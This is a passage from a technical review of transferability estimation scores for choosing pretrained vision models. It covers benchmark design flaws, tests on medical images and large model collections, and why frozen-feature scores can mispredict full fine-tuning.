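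They also argue that a high value suggests good accuracy on new data, but this argument is weaker. A known bound on the test error contains yᵀΘ⁻¹y, so a small value of that term keeps the bound low. By Jensen's inequality, a small yᵀΘ⁻¹y implies a large yᵀΘy. However, a large yᵀΘy does not imply a small yᵀΘ⁻¹y, because a model can learn most of the label quickly and the rest very slowly or never. This happens with encoder B, whose features cannot express 36% of the label's variance.

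The two scores differ only in the kernel. Label-gradient correlation (LGC) uses gradients from the last convolutional layer, and label-feature correlation (LFC) uses features from the layer before the head. Each score is the Pearson correlation between the entries of the kernel matrix and those of a label matrix, which has +1 for pairs of examples with the same label and −1 for all other pairs.

LFC subtracts the average similarity but does not centre the features. Cortes and colleagues warned in 2012 that these two operations differ. For the original encoders, LFC equals alignment, at 0.10 and 0.64. Adding 10 to B's first feature lowers its LFC from 0.64 to 0.13.

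For the test, Deshpande and colleagues trained 30 models of two architectures, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-169, on eight source datasets that included food, landmarks and aerial photographs. They fine-tuned every model on eight target tasks at three learning rates, and added three tasks for tests with 5 or 20 images per class. The scores used at most 25 images per class.

Fine-tuning the models in the order given by LFC, LGC or LEEP would have reached the best one in fewer than seven trials on average, compared with 15.5 for a random order. LFC also had the highest average rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy among the scores compared. It needed a moderate amount of computing time. The following table shows the times for the full target datasets, measured in multiples of the time needed to fine-tune one ImageNet ResNet-101.

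| Method | Computing the scores | Fine-tuning the top three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFC | 0.41 | 5.15 | 5.56 |
| LGC | 8.65 | 3.89 | 12.54 |
| LEEP | 0.02 | 5.01 | 5.03 |
| Fine-tuning all 30 | none | not applicable | 48.17 |

LGC is closer to the theory, but computing it took longer than fine-tuning the three models it chose.

The experiment provides limited evidence about alignment for two reasons. First, the models differed mainly in their source data, so a score could do well just by ranking models trained on aerial photographs highly for aerial-photograph tasks. Second, on the full target datasets, selecting models by how sparse their features are, which requires no labels, worked better than selecting them by LFC or LEEP, though it worked worse than both when target data were scarce. This pattern is consistent with the analysis above, in which alignment matters most with few examples,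 but a handful of tasks is weak evidence.

### All the scores on the two encoders

The next table lists the scores so far for encoders A and B. It omits NCE and LEEP because they need a source head. "Stretching" means multiplying one feature by a constant. "Copying" means repeating every example ten times, as for LogME earlier, and values after copying are in brackets. Higher scores are better except for KARE.

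| Score | A | B | Changes with stretching | Changes with copying | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-score | 0.92 | 0.64 | no | no | How well the best linear head fits the labels |
| H-score with shrinkage, α = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.56 | yes | no, if α is fixed | The same, with low-variance directions discounted |
| NLEEP, default settings | −0.69 | higher | yes | no | How well clusters in the widest directions match the classes |
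| Bhattacharyya, separate variances | −0.003 | −0.41 | no | no | How little the classes overlap, feature by feature |
| Bhattacharyya, one shared variance | −0.90 | −0.26 | yes | no | How far apart the classes are relative to their average spread |
| TransRate | 0.04 | 0.22 | hardly | no | How much less room each class takes up than the whole dataset |
| Interclass distance | 4.1 | 5.0 | yes | no | How far apart examples of different classes are |
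| LogME | −1.37 (−0.33) | −1.30 (−1.00) | yes | yes | How probable the labels are before the head has learned from them |
| Kernel-target alignment | 0.10 | 0.64 | yes | no | How much of the label lies in the widest directions |
| KARE, best λ | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.69 (0.39) | yes | yes | What error a penalised linear head would make on new data |

Scores that do not change when the features are stretched rank A first, except TransRate, which is barely affected by the distance between two classes. These scores suit a user who will train a linear head to completion on plenty of data. Alignment and the other scores that give more weight to wide directions rank B first, which is right for small samples, strong penalties or short training. Only LogME and KARE take the number of examples into account.

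## How the scores are tested, and why the tests disagree

The scores disagree even about two encoders and four inputs, so choosing a score requires tests on real models. Most published tests follow what Singh and colleagues call the standard benchmark. The candidates are eleven convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: four ResNets (with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers), three DenseNets (121, 169 and 201 layers), GoogLeNet, Inception v3, and two small networks built for mobile devices, MobileNet and MNASNet. The six target datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Aircraft, Food, Pets (breeds of cats and dogs) and DTD (textures). Fine-tuning every network on every dataset under the 20 settings described earlier takes 1,320 training runs. Researchers then compute the weighted Kendall's tau between each score and test accuracy for each dataset.

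Tests of this kind have produced contradictory results. LogME beat LEEP on eight of nine datasets in the LogME paper, but Pándy and colleagues found that LEEP did much better than LogME. NCE did better than LEEP in the LogME paper and worse in the LEEP paper.

### Changing one part of the test at a time

Agostinelli and colleagues measured how much such conclusions depend on the test set-up. They varied the candidate pool, the target dataset and the measure of agreement to build 715,000 experiments, each comparing five scores (H-score, LEEP, NLEEP, LogME and the Bhattacharyya score GBC). The measures of agreement were Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau, weighted tau and relative top-1 accuracy, which is the accuracy of the model a score ranks first divided by the best accuracy in the pool.

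To measure stability, they take two experiments that differ in only one of the three choices. They rank the five scores from best to worst in each experiment and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average tau over all such pairs is 1 if the choice never affects the ranking, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| | Choosing a source dataset for segmentation | Choosing an architecture for classification |
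|---|---|---|
| Models | 17, with the same architecture but different source datasets | 19 architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet |
| Candidate pools | every choice of 11 from the 16 not trained on the target | every choice of 14 from the 19 |
| Target datasets | 17 | 9 |
| Stability when the target dataset changes | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Stability when the measure changes | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Stability when the pool changes | 0.60 | 0.80 |
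| Most frequent winner | LogME, in 56% of experiments | NLEEP, in 73% of experiments |

The target dataset mattered most in both scenarios. Five scores form ten pairs, and a stability of 0.23 means that a new target dataset reverses 38% of them on average, where unrelated rankings would reverse half. In one example from segmentation, GBC beat the H-score with every candidate pool when the target was CityScapes, a collection of street scenes. When the target was ADE20k, which covers many kinds of scene and has many more classes, the H-score consistently beat GBC. (A worked example elsewhere in the paper has these two datasets the other way round, but the description of the plotted results supports this version.)

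The design probably understates the effect of the pool. Two pools of 11 models drawn from the same 16 share at least six models, and usually seven or eight, whereas two target datasets may have nothing in common. NLEEP ranked last in one scenario and first in the other, where both the kind of pool and the task were different.

The best score to use can also depend on the measure. For choosing among architectures, NLEEP did best in 80% of the experiments under weighted tau, and LogME in 8%. Under relative top-1 accuracy, LogME did best in 53% and NLEEP in 30%. NLEEP is therefore the better choice for ranking the whole pool, and LogME is better for picking a single model to fine-tune.

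Agostinelli and colleagues recommend varying all three choices and aggregating the results. When a test compares tasks, they recommend giving all tasks the same number of classes. Aggregation takes little extra computing, because their 715,000 experiments reuse only 443 fine-tuning outcomes. This reuse also means that the experiments are far from independent. NLEEP's win rate of 73% comes from nine target datasets, and a few more datasets could change it considerably.

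### A fixed order that ignores the task

Singh and colleagues asked whether a score needs any information about the target task to do well on the standard benchmark. They ranked the eleven networks once and used the same ranking for every dataset: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, MobileNet, MNASNet. The table gives weighted tau correlations with the measured accuracies.

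| | Fixed order | LogME | NLEEP | H-score | SFDA | TransRate | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| DTD | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
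| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The fixed order ties with the H-score on CIFAR-10 and beats every score on the other five datasets. The paper lists and reports results for six datasets, but its text puts ResNet-152 first on eight of ten, and the conference slides mention eight datasets. The average of 0.91 covers the six in the table.

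One can object that the fixed order was chosen partly with knowledge of the results. It does not strictly follow model size, although Singh (2026) describes it that way in *How NOT to benchmark your transferability estimation metric*, a blog post about the paper. ResNet-101 comes below DenseNet-201 despite having more than twice as many weights (about 45 million against 20 million), and Inception v3 comes below the much smaller GoogLeNet. The paper describes the rule as combining size with alternation between ResNets and DenseNets, which is the kind of rule one might settle on after seeing the accuracies.

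The alternation makes a large difference. Ranking strictly by number of weights gives a weighted tau of only about 0.63 with the fixed order. Since the fixed order is close to the measured rankings, the strict order would probably average between 0.5 and 0.7 on the benchmark, roughly LogME's level.

Earlier results also suggest the fixed order would have been hard to guess. In the original LogME experiments, on a similar pool, Inception v3 was on average a better choice than ResNet-152. Someone relying on those results would have put Inception v3 near the top, but it is ninth in the fixed order.

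A single order fits the networks' rankings on all six datasets with an average tau of 0.91. Even with hindsight, nobody could find such an order if the rankings were unrelated, so the networks must finish in nearly the same order on every dataset. The benchmark therefore contains very little information about which network suits which task, and a high tau on it is not evidence that a score can predict this.

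A fairer baseline is each network's published ImageNet accuracy, which is known before any fine-tuning. *Back to the Basics on Predicting Transfer Performance* (Chaves, Valle and colleagues, 2024) compared this baseline with 13 scores on ten architectures and 11 datasets, after a search over 75 training settings. Only two scores, NCTI and ETran, were competitive with ImageNet accuracy. ETran is a later score that combines a simple classifier with a check on how closely the target data resemble the model's pretraining data. The weighted tau over all datasets combined was 0.66 for NCTI and 0.11 for the H-score.

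All ten of those architectures had been trained on ImageNet with labels. Renggli and colleagues found that choosing models by ImageNet accuracy led to large regret in two of their pools, so this baseline's performance also depends on which models are candidates.

### How a dominant model inflates weighted tau

Because weighted tau gives most of its weight to pairs that include a top model, a score can do well by recognising a few strong networks. With eleven models and weights of 1/rank, one can calculate the average weighted tau for a score that knows only a little about the pool and orders the rest at random:

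- If it only knows which model is best, it averages 0.40.
- If it only knows which three are best, but not their order, it averages 0.60.
- If it can sort the models into the best three, the middle six and the worst two, it averages 0.71.

Every score in the table above has an average below 0.60. When the same three networks lead on every dataset, a score can reach that level by measuring any property that large networks share, even one unrelated to the task.

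The H-score shows how this can happen. On small samples, it rises by chance with the number of features. The three deepest ResNets have 2,048 features each and DenseNet-201 has 1,920, while ResNet-34 has 512, so this bias alone tends to favour the leading networks. The same bias may explain the H-score's tau of 0.04 on DTD. DTD's standard training split has 1,880 images, which is fewer than the number of features in the larger ResNets, so the H-score would be at its maximum for several networks and could not rank them.

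Singh and colleagues tested the dependence on large networks by removing ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 one after another. With all four gone, every score fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets (all but DTD and Pets). Each score also dropped steeply on at least one dataset when they removed a single network.

They describe the remaining seven networks as one per family, although ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both remain. The smaller pool may also explain part of the drop. Seven models form only 21 pairs instead of 55, so each mistake has a larger effect, and the remaining networks may be closer in accuracy.

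Other pools have the same problem. RoBERTa came first on every language task in the LogME paper. In a test of object detectors, one version of YOLOv5 won four of five tasks, and in a comparison of vision transformers, the larger ViT-B won eight of eleven.

### Near-ties and the noise in a reference ranking

Removing the dominant models leaves candidates of similar accuracy, and their measured order depends partly on chance. Suppose random variation between training runs gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Two models whose true accuracies differ by 0.2 points will then appear in the wrong order 32% of the time, compared with 1% for two models that differ by a full point.

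Ranking errors among the top models lower weighted tau the most. If the best three of eleven models are practically tied, even a score that matched every model's true accuracy would lose an average of 0.12 in weighted tau by chance. This is six times the difference between LogME and the H-score in the table above, so the benchmark cannot establish which is better. Averaging over the six datasets does little to reduce this chance error if the networks finish in nearly the same order on all of them.

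Datasets on which all models do very well make this worse. Singh and colleagues advise against including datasets where accuracies reach about 99%, because the remaining differences are often within the noise of fine-tuning. They also recommend comparing networks of similar size from different families, on tasks that differ in which network does best. The last condition matters because if similar-sized networks were equally good at everything, the reference ranking would be almost entirely noise.

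Better statistics can also help. Chaves and colleagues calculated a single weighted tau from the pairs of models in all datasets, comparing models only within the same dataset. They recalculated it on 1,000 random resamples of the results to estimate its uncertainty. The pooled value varied much less between resamples than the values for single datasets, which have only ten models each.

The reference ranking also depends on the training method. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) points out that some users fine-tune the whole network while others train only the last layer or attach a new classifier, and that current scores often ignore the difference. Most scores give each model a single value on a dataset, so if two training methods lead to different rankings, the score's ranking cannot match both.

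### Score gaps and accuracy gaps

A user may want to know whether the model with the higher score is better by enough to justify using a larger network. Singh and colleagues therefore correlated the difference in score with the difference in accuracy across all pairs of networks. The correlation was weak for nearly all scores. On Pets, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of either 2.5 or 0.5 percentage points.

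If this test counts each pair in both directions, the correlation between the gaps equals the Pearson correlation between the scores and the accuracies. Early papers reported the Pearson correlation, and later ones mostly replaced it with measures of rank.

GBC is especially vulnerable because most of its values on these datasets are close together and a few are far away. Taking logarithms of the values could change its correlation a lot without changing the ranking. The result does show that users should not read the gap between two scores as an expected gain in accuracy. It is weaker evidence against using the scores to rank models, which is all the usual definition of the problem requires.

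### Tests with wider pools

Researchers have been concerned about narrow model pools since at least 2021, when Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman built benchmarks from a more diverse set of publicly available models and found that the existing methods performed poorly on them.

*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with over 42,000 experiments on 11 architectures, four source datasets and 12 target datasets. It compares 23 measures, including several distances between source and target data. When both the images and the task changed, GBC predicted fine-tuned accuracy best, while LogME and the H-score did poorly. The paper also tests the measures on DomainNet, which has the same 345 categories in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. When only the style changed, LogME and the H-score were the best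 predictors and GBC was among the weakest.

The number of classes probably explains much of this reversal. It varies between the 12 target datasets but not between the styles in DomainNet. GBC and accuracy both tend to fall as classes are added, whereas LogME tends to rise.

The best predictor overall was a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. Sorkhei and colleagues set aside a fifth of the target training images and predicted each one's label from its 200 nearest neighbours among the rest, using frozen features to find the neighbours. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Like the held-out linear probe that did well in the tests by Ding and colleagues, this classifier is tested on examples it has not used. It also measures accuracy directly, so its score should respond to the number of classes much as fine-tuned accuracy does.

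*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) has the largest recent pool, with 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families on six datasets. It uses LogME in place of fine-tuned accuracy, so it does not test transferability scores. It measures whether two random halves of a model's features give similar distances between images. DINOv2, a family of models pretrained without labels, ranked first or second by LogME on three datasets but last or next to last on this kind of stability.

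Any error in LogME carries over to such comparisons. Raju trained linear probes on random halves of the features, and their accuracy varied less for models with higher LogME, but probes can be consistent without being accurate. A full reference ranking for this pool under the standard recipe would take 20,400 training runs, which helps explain why pools with measured accuracies remain small.

Two other papers from 2026 do compare scores with measured performance. In *ModelLens*, NLEEP's weighted tau ranged from −0.73 on Aircraft to 0.79 on Pets over eight image datasets. The standard benchmark gave −0.51 on Aircraft and 0.84 on Pets, so the difference is unlikely to be just noise. One possible reason is that ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds but few types of aircraft. Differences between breeds may account for much of the variance in the features, while differences between aircraft may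 lie in directions that NLEEP's PCA step discards.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned 23 medical models on nine segmentation tasks, and seven different models came first on at least one task. This is closer to the varied rankings that Singh and colleagues ask for. Tang and colleagues also tried recommending models in a fixed order, but based it only on the models' ranks on other tasks to avoid hindsight. On four segmentation tasks, this order had a weighted tau of 0.37, while LogME, GBC and the H-score, three of the best-known scores, were all slightly below zero. A fixed order still did better than those scores in this test, but it was much less accurate than on the standard benchmark, where its weighted tau was 0.91 and the best model changes less from task to task.

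## How well the scores choose models in medical imaging and large model collections

Researchers have tested transferability scores more thoroughly in medical imaging than in any other practical application. Hospitals often have only a few hundred labelled scans for a task, so they depend on pretrained models. It is rarely obvious whether a model pretrained on everyday photographs will work better than one pretrained on other medical images.

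### Tests on two-dimensional medical images

Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues ran the first broad test of transferability scores on medical images in *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks* (2023). They fine-tuned ten ImageNet models on three tasks: classifying brain tumours, telling malignant from benign breast tissue, and telling melanoma from benign skin lesions. They tried 75 settings for each model and task, for a total of 2,250 training runs. They then compared seven scores with the fine-tuned models' balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

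No score ranked the models well on all three tasks. LogME had a Kendall's tau of 0.58 on brain tumours but a negative tau on skin lesions. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Ten models form only 45 pairs, so even a score unrelated to accuracy would have a tau above 0.25 or below −0.25 about 30% of the time.

To test how well NCE and LEEP predict accuracy on images from other collections, Chaves and colleagues computed the scores from models they had already fine-tuned. Both scores did much better on this test, and both reached a tau of 0.78 on a second set of breast tissue images. But the head of a fine-tuned model outputs the target classes themselves, so NCE and LEEP measure how well its predictions match the true labels, which is nearly the same as measuring accuracy. The result therefore doesn't help anyone choose a model before fine-tuning. In 2023, Chaves and colleagues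 advised against relying on the scores yet for medical images.

Claßen and colleagues examined whether such results depend on the sample of images or on the measure of performance. They used eight target datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. Each target had twelve ResNet-18 candidates, one pretrained on ImageNet and eleven on other MedMNIST datasets. For each target, they drew five subsets of the training images at each of five sizes (5, 10, 25, 50 and 75%) and computed the H-score, LEEP, NLEEP, LogME, SFDA, NCTI and PARC. PARC measures whether images with different labels also have different features.

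On small subsets, the ranking often depended on which images the subset contained. With 5% of the breast ultrasound images, LogME ranked a model pretrained on blood cells first in four draws and last in the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last in all five.

Even with all the training images, the scores agreed poorly with the fine-tuning results on every target. This was true for both accuracy and AUROC (the probability that a model rates a random positive example above a random negative one), so the choice of performance measure does not explain the poor agreement.

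The reference ranking was unstable too. The blood-cell model ranked third by AUROC after fine-tuning on all the breast images, but sixth and tenth after fine-tuning on two 5% subsets. A model pretrained on colon tissue tied for second by accuracy on the full breast dataset but ranked eleventh by AUROC. The breast test set has only 156 images, so an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. On the blood-cell target, all twelve models had an AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999, so no score could be expected to rank them.

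Claßen and colleagues tested no photographic target dataset under the same conditions, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that the poor agreement is specific to medical images. Near-ties between models could also explain much of the disagreement.

Their published accuracies also make it possible to check a very simple rule, which is always to choose the ImageNet model.

| Training images | Targets on which the ImageNet model was best | Average regret, ImageNet model | Average regret, random choice |
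|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 of 8 | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 5%, two draws | 11 of 16 | 1.0 point | 7.5 points |

This is a strong baseline when data are scarce. To improve on it by even one point, a score would have to pick the best model in most of the remaining cases without making new mistakes.

### InsightRank and three-dimensional scans

The candidate models in the study by Tang and colleagues are more varied. The 23 models include convolutional networks and transformers with several kinds of pretraining, plus two networks with random weights as controls. Of the 14 tasks, nine are segmentation, two are classification and three are regression, such as estimating age from a brain scan. The models' rankings changed sharply between tasks, even when the tasks all used brain scans. One convolutional network ranked first at outlining multiple sclerosis lesions and 21st at outlining arteries.

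Tang and colleagues also propose their own method, InsightRank, which compares models two at a time. It uses a different statistic of the frozen features depending on the task and on the architectures of the two models:

| Models compared | Preferred model in segmentation | Preferred model in classification and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | More points lie closest to the average of their own class | Variance is spread over more directions |
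| Two transformers | Feature vectors are shorter | Patients with similar features have more similar outcomes |
| One of each | The correct class is closer than its nearest rival by a smaller margin | Variance is spread over more directions |

The final ranking orders the models by wins minus losses.

Preferring a smaller margin seems backwards, because a smaller margin means the classes are less well separated. Tang and colleagues chose this direction because it worked on their development tasks. The rule may simply favour convolutional networks, which beat transformers with the same pretraining in 57 of 70 comparisons. Of the 253 model pairs, 132 contain one model of each kind, so the rule could fail in a pool where transformers do better.

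InsightRank had an average tau-b (a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties) of 0.431 across nine segmentation tasks. Tang and colleagues kept four of those tasks out of the method's development, and the average on those four was 0.433. The average across five classification and regression tasks was 0.352, but all five were used to develop the method, so this result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on new tasks. The established scores did much worse on the same five tasks. LogME averaged 0.055, the H-score −0.025, NLEEP −0.037 and GBC −0.189.

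The next table covers the four segmentation tasks kept out of development. It includes CC-FV, a score made for medical segmentation that measures how consistent each class's features are across patients and how varied the features are overall. Tang and colleagues used a simplified version. Regret is in Dice points.

| Method | Tau-b | Tasks with the best model in the top three | Regret of the first choice | Regret after fine-tuning the top three |
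|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRank | 0.43 | 3 of 4 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| CC-FV | 0.45 | 0 of 4 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Fixed order based on other tasks | 0.49 | 0 of 4 | 3.57 | 1.13 |
| GBC | −0.19 | 2 of 4 | 3.75 | 1.12 |
| LogME | −0.11 | 1 of 4 | 5.00 | 1.53 |
| H-score | −0.10 | 1 of 4 | 5.00 | 1.53 |

Choosing three models at random would have given an average regret of 1.75, so LogME and the H-score filtered models barely better than chance. Two of the four tasks have unreliable labels. The annotations for one were still under review, and in the other, 44 of 546 scans had no outlines and were treated as having nothing to outline.

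InsightRank's top three included the best model on four of the nine segmentation tasks, compared with an average of 1.2 tasks for three models chosen at random. Mean regret across the nine tasks was 0.24 Dice points. On the five classification and regression tasks, its top three never included the best model, but random choices of three would also miss it on all five about half the time.

Any shortlist of three from 23 models avoids 87% of the fine-tuning runs, so most of the 85.8% saving in computing time described earlier comes from using a shortlist, not from InsightRank. A good score produces a better shortlist for the same amount of computing.

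### Why a better ranking can give a worse choice

The fixed order in the table has the highest tau-b, but its top three never included the best model. GBC has the lowest tau-b, but its top three included the best model on two tasks. This can happen because most of the 253 pairs used to compute tau-b have no effect on which models make the top three.

In Kwon and colleagues' study of vision-language models, a method called SWAB found three of the five best models for a dataset of German traffic signs and ranked those three in the correct order. However, its first choice was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the best model. Kwon and colleagues' own method, TC-ESR, found only one of the five, but it was the best model, and TC-ESR ranked it first.

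Their study defines Kendall's tau unusually, which accounts for some of the conflicts they counted between tau and regret. Tau covers only models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, and equals zero if there are fewer than three. TC-ESR therefore gets a tau of zero for traffic signs despite picking the best model. Even so, when tau and regret disagreed about two methods, the one with the higher tau lost 2.5 points more on average.

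TC-ESR had a mean regret of 4.7 points over all 22 tasks, compared with 7.4 for SWAB. Much of the difference came from one dataset of retinal scans, on which SWAB had a regret of 49 points and TC-ESR had 2. Without that dataset, the means were 4.8 for TC-ESR and 5.4 for SWAB.

TC-ESR chooses the model with the lowest average regret on earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose descriptions resemble the new one. For the retinal scans, it gave nearly all the weight to the only other medical task in the collection, which used tissue slides. Without that task, TC-ESR would have lost 21 points instead of 2, so a method like this needs past results from related tasks.

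### Predicting from past results in very large collections

Past results are most useful when there are too many models to run. In the study by Tang and colleagues, extracting features took an average of 4.6 minutes per model and task. At that rate, extracting features from 47,000 models for one task would take about 3,600 hours, or five months on one machine.

*ModelLens* describes a method that learns from published results instead. Its training data are 1.62 million records covering 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, which is less than 0.4% of the possible combinations. The method works as follows:

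1. Represent each model by a learned vector, its name, its description, its size and its architecture family. Represent each dataset by a learned vector and its description, and add the type of task and the measure of performance.
2. Predict a model's general strength from its size and family, then add an adjustment for the particular combination of model, dataset, task and measure.
3. Train these predictions to put models in the right order within each dataset, task and measure, because values on different measures are not comparable.

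During training, the method randomly hides the learned vectors for some models and datasets, so it has to predict from names, descriptions and other attributes, as it must for new models and datasets.

| Test | Weighted Kendall's tau | First choice is the best model | Best model is in the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing results for known models and datasets | 0.868 | 15% | 84% |
| 609 new datasets | 0.745 | 27% | 67% |
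| 375 new models | 0.402 | 1% | 41% |

Ranking models by size alone had a weighted tau close to zero in all three tests. But matrix factorisation, a standard recommendation method that uses only past results, reached 0.843 on the missing results, so the collected records seem to matter more on that test than the details of ModelLens. New models are the hardest case and a common one, because users often want to know whether a recent release is better than the established choices.

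On eight well-known image datasets, ModelLens averaged a weighted tau of 0.37 without running any of the candidate models, while LogME averaged 0.23. LogME did better on Aircraft, Cars, DTD and Pets, where it averaged 0.57 and ModelLens averaged 0.43, but on the other four datasets LogME averaged −0.11 and ModelLens 0.30. Adding features from a pass through each candidate raised ModelLens's overall average to 0.61, so past results and frozen features seem to provide different information.

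However, the records of published results include models that people prompted or used unchanged as well as models they fine-tuned, so they don't measure fine-tuning success alone. The eight image datasets are also widely used, so the records probably contain many results on them or on similar data. They would contain far fewer relevant results for a hospital's private collection of an unusual type of scan.

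### Using a score as a filter

A user who has enough compute for several fine-tuning runs can try a score's top few models and keep the best, rather than relying on its first choice. In the table of four segmentation tasks, fine-tuning LogME's top three models instead of only its first choice reduced the regret from 5.0 to 1.5 Dice points.

A filter also takes little computing for a pool of this size. Tang and colleagues needed about 1.8 hours per task to extract features from all 23 models, roughly a sixth of the 11 or so hours they needed to fine-tune one model on one task. Filtering is therefore worthwhile if it improves the shortlist more than spending the same time on extra fine-tuning would. Once the features are stored, a user can calculate held-out nearest-neighbour accuracy, which did best in the large test by Sorkhei and colleagues. But the fixed order, which needs no features from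 the new task, gave a better shortlist than LogME or the H-score, so a user with good records of past tasks may gain nothing from either score.

It makes sense to include on the shortlist a default model, such as the ImageNet model in the tests by Claßen and colleagues, and a network with no pretraining, because a score that ranks only pretrained models cannot show when a network without pretraining would do well. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a network with random initial weights came second at estimating age from brain scans and third at estimating the time since a stroke. Claßen and colleagues report that, on three datasets of abdominal scans, ResNet-18 networks trained only on the target data beat all of their fine-tuned models, although the training set-ups differed.

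Past results could narrow a collection of thousands of models to about 30 before anyone extracts features. Based on the figures for ModelLens, this step would discard the best model for a third of new datasets.

With very small datasets, it may be better to skip the scores and fine-tune every candidate. The scores are least stable on small samples, and fine-tuning on them takes the least computing. Claßen and colleagues used about 0.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity to tune and train all the candidates on the full breast ultrasound dataset, compared with 69 kilowatt-hours for their largest dataset. The harder problem with small datasets is finding enough labelled test images to tell the fine-tuned models apart.

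## Why frozen features can mispredict full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a shortlist protects the user against a score that measures the wrong property. A score computed from frozen features may do so if the user goes on to train the encoder. The usual reasoning for relying on it goes like this:

1. The score measures how well a simple head would do on the frozen features.
2. Full fine-tuning starts from the same features.
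3. A model with a higher score will therefore be better after full fine-tuning.

Step 1 is roughly true of the H-score, LogME and KARE if there are enough examples, and step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 needs a further assumption. Let P_m be the accuracy of model m with a good simple head, and let G_m be the extra accuracy it gains when training also updates the encoder, so that T_m = P_m + G_m. If model i has the higher P, it stays ahead of model j only if

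G_j − G_i < P_i − P_j

The ranking is safe if all candidates gain about the same amount, or if they differ much more in P than in G.

Gains might differ for several reasons. Features change during training, so an encoder can acquire information it lacks. Encoder B's features, for example, leave 36% of the label's variance unexplained, and fine-tuning could reduce that share. Earlier layers may also hold useful information that the last layer discards, and most scores use only the last layer. Finally, the result depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the head's starting weights.

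### Masked autoencoders and the linear probe

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He et al., 2021) provides the best-known case of probe and fine-tuning rankings disagreeing. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing images with most of their patches missing, typically 75%. The table compares the ImageNet classification accuracy of the same vision transformer, ViT-B, after pretraining without labels by MAE and three other methods. DINO and MoCo v3 learn to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, and BEiT predicts codes for missing patches. The probe accuracies come from *Stare at What You See* (2022) and the fine-tuned accuracies from He et al.

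| Pretraining | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2% | 82.8% | 4.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% | 6.5 |
| MAE | 68.0% | 83.6% | 15.6 |
| BEiT | 56.7% | 83.2% | 26.5 |

Kendall's tau between the rankings by probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy is −0.5. Probe accuracies span 21.5 points, but fine-tuned accuracies span only 0.8, too little for their exact order to mean much. The same network reaches 82.3% without pretraining. The reversal is clearer for a larger network, ViT-L. MoCo v3 has higher probe accuracy than MAE, but after full fine-tuning it reaches 84.1%, while MAE reaches 85.9%.

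To find out where the gain came from, He and colleagues trained only the last few of ViT-L's 24 blocks. A linear probe on MAE's features reached 73.5% accuracy. Training half of the last block, which is like adding a small nonlinear head, raised this to 79.1%, and training the whole block raised it to 81.0%. Training four to six blocks came close to the 84.9% of full fine-tuning. A nonlinear head therefore closed about half of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning, so the linear head contributed about as much to the gap as the frozen encoder. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports a similar result for masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10, where training the last block alone came within 2% of the best accuracy.

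Kaiming He and colleagues explain that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstruction, which matters little for recognising objects. Fine-tuning can adapt these layers, but a linear probe uses them unchanged.

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" calls probe and fine-tuning results "largely uncorrelated", which is too strong. Its tables include 15 versions of MAE that differ in decoder width, reconstruction target, image augmentation or the handling of missing patches. Across these, the correlation between probe and fine-tuned accuracy is about 0.57. But the probe exaggerates the differences between versions. For example, giving the encoder placeholder tokens for the missing patches lowers probe accuracy by 14 points and fine-tuned accuracy by only 0.7. So probe accuracy is somewhat useful for comparing variants of one pretraining method, and much less so for comparing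 different methods. ImageNet is also an extreme case, because its 1.28 million labelled images provide plenty of data for changing the encoder during fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Updating the encoder can also reduce accuracy on data that differs from the training data. Kumar and colleagues tested their models on ten such datasets, for example photographs after training on sketches. Full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probes 66.2%, although full fine-tuning did better on data like the training set.

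Suppose the label is y = x₁ + x₂, and a pretrained encoder computes the single feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the label. The head multiplies this feature by v. x₂ is 0 in every training example.

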